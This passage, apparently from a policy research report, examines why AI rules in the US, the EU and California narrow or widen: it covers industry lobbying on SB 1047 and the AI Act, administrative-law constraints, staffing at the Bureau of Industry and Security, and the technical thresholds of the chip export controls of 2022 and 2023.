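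Later work suggests that comments have less influence. The Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?* reports that agencies made some change on 42 percent of the issues commenters raised about economically important rules. Requests to clarify wording succeeded more than half the time, but requests to change substance succeeded much less often. Commenters who attacked a rule's legal basis got the most detailed replies but rarely a change of policy.

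Love found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text, which fits this pattern. According to Tran and colleagues, Love also found that agencies often cite comments they go on to reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love attributes this to agencies wanting to keep their own policy while building a record that will stand up in court. An agency may therefore cite a trade association throughout a preamble because it is preparing to defend itself against that association.

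Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, studied individual obligations instead of whole rules. They used AI tools to match about 70,000 comments from 36 Environmental Protection Agency rulemakings to 12,243 proposed obligations, and had people check samples of the output. The agency revised 69 percent of the obligations that at least five commenters had addressed, and 51.5 percent of the others. But when Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rule, they could not distinguish the difference from chance, so it may only reflect that contested rules change more overall. Obligations that drew opposition changed about as often as those that drew support. Most of the revised obligations had drawn no comments.

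That last result may be overstated. More than half of all comments to the agency arrive only as attachments, a format many organisations use, and Fan and Yao could include only a sample of those. An obligation that looks uncontested may have drawn a trade association's objection in a PDF outside their sample. Their method also does not capture what anyone told officials in person.

Nobody has yet measured the effect of comments on AI rules. Tran and colleagues studied who supplies evidence in 40 dockets, many of which never led to a rule. In comments of equal length, trade associations, universities, governments and civil society groups cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as individual companies did. In a separate survey that Tran and colleagues cite, former environmental regulators said they valued comments containing data and technical recommendations. So if AI companies have special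 influence, it probably doesn't come from the sources they cite in comments. It could still come from what they know about their own products, which they can share without citing sources.

### Channels outside the comment file

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews about how AI companies influence policy. They spoke in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and think-tank experts, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions officials consider at all, came up most often, in 15 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence through academia in 10, and control of information about the technology in nine. Only one expert mentioned flooding officials with information, which critics of the comment process often fear.

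These numbers measure what experts consider important, not what worked. The interviewers gave each expert a list of mechanisms to choose from, so the ranking depends partly on the list. Most of the experts did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was captured, though many worried about the level of industry influence. Their main fear was that companies would get weak rules or none.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) call regulatory capture an emergency. They sorted 249 instances of capture from 100 news articles into 27 mechanisms, including lobbying, private meetings and the hiring of former officials. The collection is a useful list of things to look for, but they state that it does not measure how much capture occurs.

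### Anthropic's letter on SB 1047

In July 2024 Anthropic wrote to Senator Wiener, offering to support the bill if he amended it. Anthropic's main requests can be compared with the final text.

| Anthropic's request | Final text, August 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the state's power to act before any harm | Main penalties need harm or imminent risk, but courts can still issue injunctions | Largely granted |
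| Abolish the planned Frontier Model Division | Division dropped, some of its jobs moved to an existing agency | Largely granted |
| Remove references to perjury | Signed statement instead | Granted |
| Drop the duty to publish uniform prices | Dropped | Granted |
| Drop identity checks by operators of large computing clusters | Kept, with a cap on penalties | Refused |

The requests in Anthropic's letter came about three weeks before the amendments and closely match them. Wiener also said in a statement on the amendments that "we accepted a number of very reasonable amendments proposed", which is evidence that the requests influenced them. *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* (Crouse, 2024), which reprints the statement, reports that Anthropic got the state to remove language on legal action by the Attorney General. That overstates the change, since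 the Attorney General could still have sued, but the letter clearly had an effect.

The size of the letter's effect is less certain. Other companies objected to some of the same clauses, and Wiener needed votes in the Assembly and then the governor's signature. The amendments also came as the bill left the Assembly's fiscal committee, where a new state office is an obvious target for savings. Even without the letter, some of these clauses would probably have been removed, though in differently worded amendments. Anthropic wrote the letter after the cuts of June 2024, when legislators removed the ban on starting to train a dangerous model and added the $100 million test, so it cannot explain them.

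Google, Meta, OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, and eight of California's members of Congress wrote against it. They failed to stop it in the legislature, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. His stated reasons did not match the companies' position well. He complained that the bill ignored smaller models, and none of these companies was asking California to regulate more of them. His reasons were closer to those of the members of Congress, who complained that the bill concentrated on large-scale disasters and neglected harms such as discrimination. Anthropic had told Newsom after the amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Wiener had given up much of the bill's enforcement to get that lukewarm endorsement.

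### OpenAI, Mistral and Aleph Alpha in Europe

In September 2022, while the AI Act was being negotiated, OpenAI sent European officials a paper arguing that its general-purpose systems, such as the language model GPT-3, were not high-risk in themselves. OpenAI also objected to an amendment that would have classed systems as high-risk if they generated text or images that people might take for human work, and suggested relying on the Act's labelling rules instead. Time magazine obtained the paper from the European Commission through a freedom-of-information request and reported on it in June 2023. Parliament's text of the same month left out the amendment and did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk.

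The outcome matches OpenAI's request, but the rest of the case that its lobbying caused the outcome is weak. Microsoft and Google had made similar arguments, and Parliament had a sound drafting reason to keep general-purpose models out of the high-risk category, which is based on intended purpose. OpenAI avoided the high-risk label but got the foundation-model duties of Article 28b instead.

The pressure in late 2023 came from European firms. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, helped Mistral, a French developer founded that year. Two experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues each independently mentioned O, who had been known as a critic of the technology industry before he lobbied for a provision to exempt Mistral from the Act's requirements. Birhane and colleagues describe him as a shareholder in and adviser to Mistral. In November, the news site Euractiv reported that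 Mistral was behind French opposition to rules for foundation models, and that the German developer Aleph Alpha had high-level connections in the German establishment. Within days, France, Germany and Italy circulated their joint paper asking for self-regulation.

This is good evidence of access and a fairly good match. But both governments also wanted a domestic AI industry that could compete with American companies, and might have resisted the rules without any lobbying. The companies' argument was nearly the same as the governments' industrial policy, which is partly why it worked. Outsiders can't separate the effects of the two without the ministries' own papers.

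The companies changed their governments' positions more than they changed the law. The law kept the tiers that the joint paper opposed. Experts told Wei and colleagues that industry had tried to raise the compute threshold for the upper tier, but the negotiators lowered it. The exemption for open-source models, which Microsoft had also asked for, does not cover models in that tier.

Companies tried again in July 2025, when the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties. The Commission publicly refused, and the duties on model developers began on time that August. In November it proposed postponing the high-risk rules. Birhane and colleagues treat the Commission's programme of "simplifying" the Act as the uncritical adoption of an industry demand. The missing technical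 standards are another reason for the delay. They explain why the Commission postponed only the rules that depended on them, when simply doing what the companies asked would have meant pausing the duties on model developers too.

Birhane and colleagues also point out that the Code of Practice, drafted with industry participation, grew weaker until its protections for human rights were optional. But this is the kind of correlation Carpenter warned about, because the Act's definition of systemic risk could have led drafters to the same text without any contact with companies.

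### Nvidia and the chip rules

Nvidia publicly attacked the AI Diffusion rule as soon as the Biden administration released it, but how much the company contributed to the rule's withdrawal is unknown, because the change of administration and protests from allies also worked against the rule.

The H20 chip is a better test because the case includes a lobbying failure. On 9 April 2025 the American broadcaster NPR reported that the White House had shelved a plan to restrict the H20 after Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, attended a dinner at President Trump's club in Florida. That same day the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the chip to China, as the company disclosed the following week, so the dinner was not proof of influence.

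In July, Huang met the president, and soon afterwards Nvidia announced both the meeting and the government's promise to grant the licences. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the sales were part of a deal with Beijing over rare-earth magnets. Both accounts may be true, since a company eager to sell to China gives negotiators something to offer. Nvidia then agreed to pay the government 15 percent of the revenue, which suggests that the government was also bargaining for itself.

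Nvidia had a clearer success in Congress. The GAIN AI Act, proposed in late 2025, would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Nvidia opposed it, while Amazon and Microsoft, which buy huge numbers of those chips, reportedly supported it. Congressional leaders left it out of the annual defence bill, which did include investment screening. This loss doesn't show up in comparisons of proposed and final rules, because the control never reached an agency. The remote access rule of November 2026 went against Nvidia, restricting some of the overseas data centres that buy its products.

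### Political money and New York's RAISE Act

Unlike the other cases, campaign spending usually comes with no request to change a particular clause. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, helped launch a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums. Its funders pledged more than $100 million. That November it named as its first target Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's Assembly. A month later Governor Hochul signed the Act on condition of changes that removed the ban on releasing unsafe models and cut the penalties.

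There is little evidence that the money caused the cuts, although the cuts came after it. The committee was attacking Bores, one of the defenders of the stronger text, in a different election. The threat may still have influenced other politicians who saw it. Hochul also had SB 53 as a model, and a near-identical text in New York would have given companies a single standard. Company letters to her office or meeting attendance records might show whether anyone asked for the ban to be removed, but New York's negotiations on chapter amendments leave few such records.

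Several of the biggest technology companies lobbied for a federal moratorium on state AI laws, the industry's largest known request, but the Senate rejected it almost unanimously. President Trump later revived part of the aim by executive order.

### Lobbying for stronger rules

Lobbying also produced some of the broadest texts. Three advocacy groups sponsored California's SB 1047, meaning that they helped develop the bill and campaigned for it. Elon Musk and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also backed it, but Newsom vetoed it. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, began pressing the EU to cover general-purpose systems in 2021, when the Commission's proposal did not mention them. Authors' and musicians' organisations pressed for openness about training data, and the duty to summarise that data is the only part of Parliament's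 text on models that expanded before adoption.

A campaign group that influences the first draft makes it broader, so some later narrowing is one lobby undoing the work of another. That narrowing can still do harm, but a count of industry victories between introduction and final text leaves out the other side's earlier victories.

Companies sometimes ask for stronger rules as well. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it, and in February 2026 it gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. In the law review article *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) distrusts technology-specific laws, partly on the grounds that the largest firms will shape them and entrench themselves. On that theory, lobbying should make controls broader and more expensive, to keep rivals out. Amazon's and Microsoft's reported support for the GAIN AI Act fits the theory,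 but most of the other cases do not, since the large developers mainly asked for less regulation. Only three of the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues discussed using AI regulation against competitors, and one thought such barriers hardly mattered when a training run costs a billion dollars.

### What the comment file leaves out

Researchers study comments because US agencies publish them, with names and dates, next to the text that commenters wanted to change. Many comments also have a purpose other than persuasion. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research on organised interests that submitted huge comments, apparently to pack the record for later litigation. Most of the chip rules had no proposal to comment on, and the licensing letters to Nvidia had no public file.

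Meeting logs provide some of the missing evidence. The White House office that reviews US rules publishes a list of its meetings with outside groups, and *Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015) used such records to study more than 1,500 reviewed rules. Rules that drew more lobbying changed more during review. Rules were also more likely to change when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. These are correlations, and lobbyists may choose rules that were already likely to change. European Commissioners must also register meetings, and one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees reported that 77 percent of high-level Commission meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry. These logs list the participants and the topic, but seldom what anyone asked for.

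US lobbying disclosures have a similar limit. They list the client, the amount spent and the bills or issues, but need not state which side the client took, so companies on opposite sides of a bill can file nearly identical forms. They do show who can afford to lobby. Wei and colleagues cite a count that found industry had hired 85 percent of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023.

Leaked papers and freedom-of-information releases are scarcer but much more useful, because they contain the request itself. Without the documents that Time obtained, OpenAI's objection to a particular amendment would have stayed private while its executives publicly called for AI regulation. Wei and colleagues report that such gaps between public and private positions are common in the industry. But leaks are a biased sample, because journalists publish the papers that look damaging and are unlikely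 to report a request that officials ignored.

The experts mentioned agenda-setting more than any other channel, but it leaves the least evidence because it happens before there is a published draft to amend. The most useful evidence would be the agencies' early drafts and notes from the meetings where officials discarded them, which historians may eventually get. For the rules of 2025 and 2026, companies probably had more influence than can be documented, though nobody can say how much more.

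## How do procedure, legal risk and thin staffing push rules narrower?

The way governments make rules accounts for some of the narrowing that lobbying cannot explain. In the US, an agency can drop a clause after public comment much more easily than it can add one, and companies covered by a rule can sue more easily than people who want it to go further. Most of this does not apply to export controls, which narrow in other ways. Staff shortages also matter, but they explain late and missing rules better than rules that officials published and then suspended.

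### Why cutting is safer than adding

The comment stage in US rulemaking comes from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. Courts require a final rule to be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, because otherwise people would have commented on the wrong text. Judges usually ask whether interested people should have anticipated the change. If not, they can strike the new provision down, and the agency has to propose it and take comments again.

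An agency can usually drop a clause from a proposed rule without violating the fair-notice requirement, because anyone who reads a proposal knows that the agency might not adopt it. The leading case is the Supreme Court's 2007 decision in *Long Island Care at Home v. Coke*. In 1974 the Labor Department proposed minimum-wage and overtime protection for many home-care workers employed by outside companies. Its final rule a year later excluded all such workers. The Court held that the notice was fair because the proposal showed that the Department was considering the question and might decide it either way.

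A court can strike down provisions that an agency adds after proposing a rule, as a federal appeals court did in *Shell Oil v. EPA* (1991). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had proposed a definition of hazardous waste in 1978. Its final rule of 1980 also covered any mixture that contained a listed waste and any residue left after treating one, which stopped companies from escaping the rule by diluting or processing their waste. The court threw out both provisions because the proposal had not given notice of them, and the EPA had to reissue them 11 years after it first adopted them.

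This problem probably affects anti-evasion clauses most, because drafters often learn of a gap only when a commenter points it out. That may be partly why the Treasury put its view on combining the compute of several small models in the preamble to its 2024 investment rule rather than in the regulation's text.

Courts can also reject a rule that was narrowed after it was proposed. In *Environmental Integrity Project v. EPA* (2005), the agency had proposed to confirm that state regulators could add monitoring requirements to pollution permits, then adopted the opposite reading. The same appeals court rejected the switch. An agency can generally abandon a proposal, but adopting its opposite without warning is riskier.

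An agency can protect itself by proposing several options. The Treasury's 2024 proposal listed three prohibition thresholds, so it could safely adopt any of them, but a figure below all three might have needed a new round of comment. This gives agencies a reason to start with a broad draft, and some of the later narrowing may only reflect an agency keeping its options open. The Treasury's October 2026 proposal to ban investment in Chinese developers of any AI system lets it narrow the ban in almost any way. If it wanted to add a sector instead, a new 30-day comment period would use up almost a third of the 96 days between the close of comments and its legal deadline. Legislatures don't have this constraint, so the EU's negotiators could add a whole chapter on general-purpose models to the AI Act, and California's legislators could strengthen SB 1047's audits while weakening its penalties.

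### The threat of a lawsuit

A company that must obey a rule can nearly always show a court that the rule injures it. But someone who thinks the rule should have covered more companies must show that the omission harmed them personally and that a court could remedy the harm, which the Supreme Court called "substantially more difficult" in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). For American investment in Chinese AI, it is hard to think of anyone who could show this. An agency's lawyers therefore hear mostly about the legal risks of covering too much.

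*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, decided on 28 June 2024, increased the legal risk of writing broad rules. Since 1984, courts had generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that deference, and judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. An agency that chooses the broadest of several reasonable readings can therefore lose if a judge thinks a narrower one is better. Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion, for example to define a term.

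The decision came a week after the Treasury issued its first proposal on outbound investment, and the department records that one commenter told it to be mindful of the ruling. Another challenged the rule under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the programme's legal basis at the time, which does not let the president regulate the export of "information or informational materials". The commenter argued that the rule's real target was access to American expertise and professional networks, which is information.

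The Treasury answered that the Act "unambiguously authorizes" the regulation of transactions in foreign-owned property, and that the rule covered only transactions. Giving a Chinese company access to expertise or contacts was not a covered transaction. So an American investor may introduce a Shenzhen start-up to customers and coach its managers, as long as the investor makes no covered investment in it, even though such help was what most worried the Treasury. Comparing the proposed and final rules would not reveal this substantial limit, because the Treasury had already built it into the proposal.

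Legal risk had less visible effect after that. Four months after *Loper Bright*, the Treasury still chose the widest notice threshold it had proposed and refused to narrow its definition of an AI system. In December 2025 Congress gave the programme its own statute and told the Treasury to set the technical parameters, an express grant of the kind still allowed under *Loper Bright*. Ten months later the Treasury proposed its flat ban on AI investment. The sequence suggests that agencies draft more broadly when their legal authority is secure, but a new administration was also in office by then.

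Cost-benefit review can also push rules narrower. Suppose an agency is choosing between a threshold that covers 50 deals a year and one that covers 500, and each deal costs $40,000 to check. The wider version costs $18 million more a year. Its benefit is a smaller chance that a foreign army gains some capability, which nobody can credibly express in dollars. White House reviewers must therefore weigh a dollar cost against a benefit described only in words. It is hard to establish how often this has narrowed an AI control, because agencies have kept poor records of what changes during review. President Trump's 2025 order that agencies identify ten rules for repeal for each new one would have added to the pressure, but it exempts national security rules.

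### Why export controls shrink after they take effect

Export control rules avoid most of these pressures, because section 4821 of title 50 largely exempts them from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on public comment and court review. When BIS issues a rule without first proposing it, the final rule doesn't have to be a logical outgrowth of a proposal. *Loper Bright* hardly applies either, because the Court based its decision on the court-review provisions from which section 4821 exempts these rules. A company can still raise constitutional objections or argue that BIS acted entirely outside its powers, but those cases are harder to win. The White House still reviews export control rules, because the order requiring review exempts many foreign affairs rules but not rules on exports of civilian goods.

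If procedure causes narrowing, export controls should be nearly at full strength when they are first published and shrink later, when officials change their minds. They should also be as easy to widen as to narrow. The record since 2025 fits both predictions quite well. BIS issued the AI Diffusion and affiliates rules without proposing them first, then retreated from both. It restricted remote access to chips just as abruptly.

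BIS wrote two draft rules in 2024, on cloud customers and large models, under emergency and defence production laws, so they had a comment stage. Both stalled, but they are a weak comparison for judging the effect of procedure, because the change of administration could have ended them under any procedure.

GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), an audit of BIS's resources, notes that Section 1758, the 2018 mandate on emerging technologies, requires a notice and comment period, unlike most export control work. BIS made little use of the mandate for AI while writing long chip rules under its other powers. Officials had good reason to avoid Section 1758 when those powers offered a faster route.

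### Staff, money and workload

BIS has grown since 2013, but the part that writes rules and reviews licences has not.

| Year | Budget | Staff | Licence applications processed | Average processing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | About $93 million | 403 funded positions | 24,782 | – |
| 2023 | About $190 million | – | 37,943 | 38 days |
| 2024 | About $190 million | 585 funded positions, 533 filled | About 40,000 | 60 days |
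| 2025 | About $190 million, $20 million of it withheld | – | About 30,500 | 62 days |
| 2026 | $235 million | About 430 employees in spring | – | – |

The table mixes fiscal and calendar years. Most of its 2013 and 2023 figures come from GAO. The 2025 workload comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress*, and the 2026 budget comes from Torres (2026), *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. The 2024 workload and 2026 headcount are calculated from percentages in TTNews' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a reprinted Bloomberg investigation from April 2026. According to the Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*, the White House budget office withheld the $20 million in March 2025, and senators called this illegal.

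GAO found that more than half of the positions BIS added between 2013 and 2024 went to a new office for the security of communications technology. Enforcement grew from 171 positions to 247. Export Administration, the unit that drafts rules and reviews licences, went from 217 to 218, while licence applications rose by 53 percent. BIS last made a long-term staffing plan in 2016 and stopped mentioning it in budget requests after fiscal 2017.

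TTNews reports that nearly a fifth of Export Administration's 218 staff had left by spring 2026, including at least 15 licensing officers. Ten of its 12 most senior posts had changed hands, and an office set up to coordinate controls with allies had no staff. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had asked for $239 million for its defence-related work alone in fiscal 2026, according to its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025). Congress gave it slightly less than that for all its work.

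The 2027 request is much larger, at $450 million, but little of it would help with drafting rules. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, his testimony to Congress as head of the agency, Kessler (2026) asked for 370 more enforcement positions and 38 more in Export Administration. The 38 are engineers and technical experts who would mainly support enforcement cases.

The US Treasury's outbound screening programme shares an office with the staff of CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investment in American companies, so its headcount is harder to measure than its workload. The Treasury has handled roughly 100 notifications and answered more than 50 frequently asked questions. The law also limited how far the programme could grow inside that office. A 2018 statute requires the duties of the assistant secretary in charge to be "principally related to" CFIUS, and one commenter argued in 2024 that staff hired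 under the same statute faced a similar limit. The Treasury replied that CFIUS would remain the main work in budget, personnel and time, which could be true only while outbound screening stayed the smaller job.

In May 2024 the European Commission said its AI Office would have more than 140 staff in five units. Only two of them, on regulation and on AI safety, dealt mainly with the AI Act, while the others covered matters such as research and innovation policy. The Office supervises every developer of general-purpose models on the EU market and, since the 2026 amending law, many AI systems. BIS had about four times as many funded positions in 2024 and could not handle all its work either.

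### What thin staffing does to a draft

Narrow technical controls take a lot of work to write. For each candidate technology, the Bureau of Industry and Security's emerging technology staff assess how mature it is, whether the United States leads, who supplies the parts and whether foreigners already sell it. Someone then has to write a definition that engineers can apply and test it for loopholes. When analysts leave, the obvious shortcut is to control fewer technologies. Jacob Feldgoise, a data analyst at Georgetown University, told Bloomberg that the cuts "reduce the agency's capacity to draft and revise export control rules". Export Compliance Daily's *Led by Project 2025 Contributors, BIS Resumes Certain Licenses* (2025) had reported similar fears when two of the agency's veteran rule experts, Matt Borman and Eileen Albanese, were leaving.

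The list of regulatory actions kept by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) fits this account. Between October 2024 and 20 January 2025, BIS published the AI Diffusion rule, new controls on laboratory equipment and a rule on checking buyers of advanced chips. From then until the end of September 2025, it lists 13 actions. Four were guidance or a press release, and most of the others changed lists of companies or the treatment of particular countries. Apart from a correction to one of the January rules, none seems to have set a new technical limit on AI or computing hardware. BIS also missed its own deadline for replacing the AI Diffusion rule.

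BIS has lately been hearing less from companies, which a short-staffed agency might be expected to rely on for data. Its emerging technology staff routinely work through an advisory committee that includes industry members, but Timura and Toussaint (2026), in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up*, say the agency has curtailed communication between its staff and industry. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, also describes less engagement. BIS may therefore be drafting with fewer analysts and less outside information, which would make errors more likely but would not particularly favour narrow rules.

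Licensing figures suggest that headcount alone did not slow the work. Average processing time had already reached 60 days in 2024, before the departures, and rose by only two days in 2025. In 2023 BIS processed about 174 applications for each position in Export Administration. The load was about the same in 2025 if about 175 people handled that year's 30,500 applications, though this is a crude measure because many of those staff don't process licences. The loss of experienced people and the 43-day government shutdown could each have slowed the work. Several people also told Bloomberg that Kessler insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence. A person familiar with the agency denied that tighter control had caused a backlog.

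### Too few people, or too little will?

In a July 2026 letter to the Commerce Department, Senator Elizabeth Warren said that BIS had added nobody to the Entity List since 9 October 2025, after adding 465 parties in 2023 (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She asked whether the agency had refused to add more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks. If press reports of that refusal are right, a lack of analysts cannot explain it, because staff had already done much of the analysis and political leaders declined to use it. The list also stopped growing in the month that Washington and Beijing agreed their trade truce.

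The remote access rule of November 2026 is a better test. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) describes it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A shortage of drafters could explain why outsiders wrote the rule, but not why they also ordered it. The day before the announcement, Robbins, Schmitz and Larson reported in *Commerce Department under pressure for delaying export controls on Nvidia chips* (2026) that the department was under scrutiny for clearing Chinese companies to handle Nvidia chips despite the concerns of cabinet officials and intelligence agencies. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive.

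This suggests that political will was the main limit on that rule. The rule came out once senior officials outside the Commerce Department wanted it, even though BIS was still short of staff. The unusual wording may also have been BIS's way of distancing itself from a rule it had not wanted.

Capacity still matters. The rule relied on a measure of chip performance and a list of controlled chips that BIS engineers had developed over several years, so drafting it took little new technical work. A control on a technology that BIS has never defined, such as brain-computer interfaces, would require that work first. Staffing has more to do with whether new tools are developed than with whether officials use the ones they have, which seems to depend on their will to act.

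### Do short-staffed agencies write broader rules?

Thin staffing may also favor broad rules, because a detailed rule takes up staff time before publication, while a simple broad one passes much of the work to the companies that must obey it. For the affiliates rule, BIS could have investigated subsidiaries and listed them one by one, but it chose an ownership test that left exporters to research who owned their customers. According to TTNews, career staff had warned that the rule would be difficult to implement, though a person familiar with the agency disputes this. The Treasury's proposed ban on AI investment would likewise spare its staff from updating compute thresholds every year or two.

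Thin staffing does not reliably produce narrower text, but it can make a broad rule stricter or looser in practice. If a rule requires a licence and nobody processes the application, the exporter faces a ban that no official chose to impose. American chip companies told the Semiconductor Industry Association that licences to ship to allies such as Canada and Japan took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025.

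Thin enforcement has the opposite effect, because a ban is easy to break when nobody checks compliance. Kessler told Congress that his enforcement staff had more cases and leads than they could handle. BIS had 25 enforcement officials stationed abroad. In fiscal 2025 it completed 1,840 checks on foreign buyers in 73 countries, 54 of them before the goods were shipped. To enforce the remote access rule, BIS must now know who is renting computing power in foreign data centres, which is harder to track than shipments of chips.

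## How does the difficulty of defining AI technology change a rule's scope?

Nobody can measure how dangerous a chip or a model is, so drafters must use a proxy they can measure or name. Any proxy will cover some harmless things and miss some dangerous ones. This explains much of the change in AI controls, which widens some rules and narrows others. BIS widened its limits on AI chips after its first definition failed. Compute thresholds cover more models every year even without amendment, and anyone who wants a narrower rule can cite that growth.

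### Four kinds of definition

| Kind of definition | Example | What it covers needlessly | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical measure | Models trained with more than 10^25 operations | A very large model that only forecasts the weather | A small model that is good at designing toxins |
| Capability | Models that match the most advanced ones | A strong model with well-tested safeguards | An ability that nobody tested for |
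| End use | AI designed for mass surveillance | A shopping centre's crowd-counting software, if officials read the words broadly | A general model that a police force adopts later |
| Named actor | Companies on the Entity List | A listed company's harmless products | A new subsidiary, or a start-up nobody has heard of |

Tests based on training compute, end use and names also differ in who has the facts. A developer knows its own training compute, but only the customer knows the end use, and the customer can change it. Names are easy to check, but companies can easily escape rules that rely on them. The Chinese start-up Manus, which makes AI agents, moved its legal home to Singapore, and Rhodium Group reports that the Treasury then struggled to justify reviewing an American fund's investment in it. The Treasury's October 2026 proposal would therefore also cover companies whose management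 a Chinese person can direct, by contract or otherwise, and companies whose main business activities are in China.

The chip controls show why drafters often settle for a technical measure even when they care about end use. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) gave China's military modernisation, weapons of mass destruction and human rights abuses as its reasons. But it restricted fast chips regardless of the buyer, because China deliberately blends civilian and military research. BIS said a year later that this blending made it much harder for exporters to identify purely civilian sales.

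### The chip limits of 2022

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for China if it could perform at least 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or the equivalent at other number lengths, and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. eeNews Europe's *Nvidia hobbles A100 chip to meet US export control rules* explains that the data speed matters because chips like these work in large groups, and the speed of the links between them limits what the group can do.

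Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. About a month later the company had a version for China, the A800, with links of 400 gigabytes a second. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* describes its other main specifications as the same or nearly the same. Nvidia then made a version of its next chip, the H100, for China. Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia creates pared back H100 GPU for export to China called H800* reports that the H800's links ran at about half the speed of the H100's and that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent all used the chip. Nvidia would not disclose the exact differences.

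The arithmetic condition was also flawed because the rule did not define an "operation". AI chips mostly do multiply-accumulate steps, which multiply two numbers and add a third. A chip that does 150 trillion of these a second on 16-bit numbers scores 2,400 if each step counts as one operation and 4,800 if it counts as two. The limit was 4,800, so the chip would reach it only under the second count.

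### The 2023 repair

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) conceded the ambiguity and replaced the measure with total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

TPP is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, where MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps a second, in trillions, and bit length is the number of bits in each number being multiplied. The 2 follows the industry convention of counting the multiplication and the addition separately. Nvidia's H100 does 500 trillion steps a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 500 × 16 = 16,000. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Chinese A800 GPU's Performance Revealed* also lists figures at 8 bits, which give the same result.

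BIS dropped the condition on link speed, and SemiAnalysis' *Wafer Wars* attributes the blocking of the A800 and H800 to this change. BIS said in one reply to commenters that it had kept the condition, but the adopted text does not contain it, and the National Law Review also reports it as removed. BIS replaced the condition with performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's silicon area in square millimetres, counting only silicon made with non-planar transistors.

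The density test makes it harder to avoid the TPP limit by splitting a chip into smaller ones. For example, a company could cut a chip of 800 square millimetres and 16,000 TPP into quarters. Each quarter would have a TPP of 4,000, which is under the limit of 4,800, and a buyer could wire the four together. But each quarter would still have a density of 20, so the new rule covers it. Cutting the chip into 16 pieces would avoid the rule, because each would have a TPP of 1,000 and the density test starts at 1,600, but the buyer would have to connect 16 times as many chips.

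The 2023 rule set two levels of control:

- A chip needs a licence if its TPP is at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of 5.92 or more.
- An exporter has to notify BIS and wait up to 25 days if the TPP is between 2,400 and 4,800 with a density of at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2.

The A800 and H800 figures below assume that Nvidia left their arithmetic speed alone.

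| Chip | Links, gigabytes a second | TPP | Density | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Not covered | Licence |
| H100 | 900 | About 16,000 | About 20 | Licence | Licence |
| H800 | About half the H100's | About 16,000 | About 20 | Not covered | Licence |
| H20 | 900 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Not covered | Not covered |

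Nvidia designed the H20 around the new limits. It has the same 814 square millimetres of silicon as the H100 but does only 74 trillion 16-bit steps a second. If it were 2 percent faster, its TPP would pass 2,400 and every export to China would need a notice. The smaller L20 and L2 were also just under limits, the L20 with a density of 3.14 against a limit of 3.2 and the L2 with a TPP of 1,544 against a limit of 1,600. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's New China AI Chips* describes the three as "perfectly straddling the line".

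Because BIS had removed the link-speed condition, Nvidia could give the H20 the H100's full link speed of 900 gigabytes a second. It also gave the chip faster memory than the H100's. Neither rule limited memory speed, which matters a great deal for running a finished model. When the government told Nvidia in April 2025 that the H20 needed a licence, the requirement also covered any other chip with the same memory or link speed, which made link speed a criterion again 18 months after its removal.

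The 2022 rule covered too little, and BIS fixed it within a year. Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023) describes BIS as recognising that its first thresholds were imperfect and reworking them. The revised rule also covered too much in places. It included Nvidia's RTX 4090, a video game card with a total processing performance (TPP) of about 5,300, so BIS had to let exporters ship such cards to China after giving notice.

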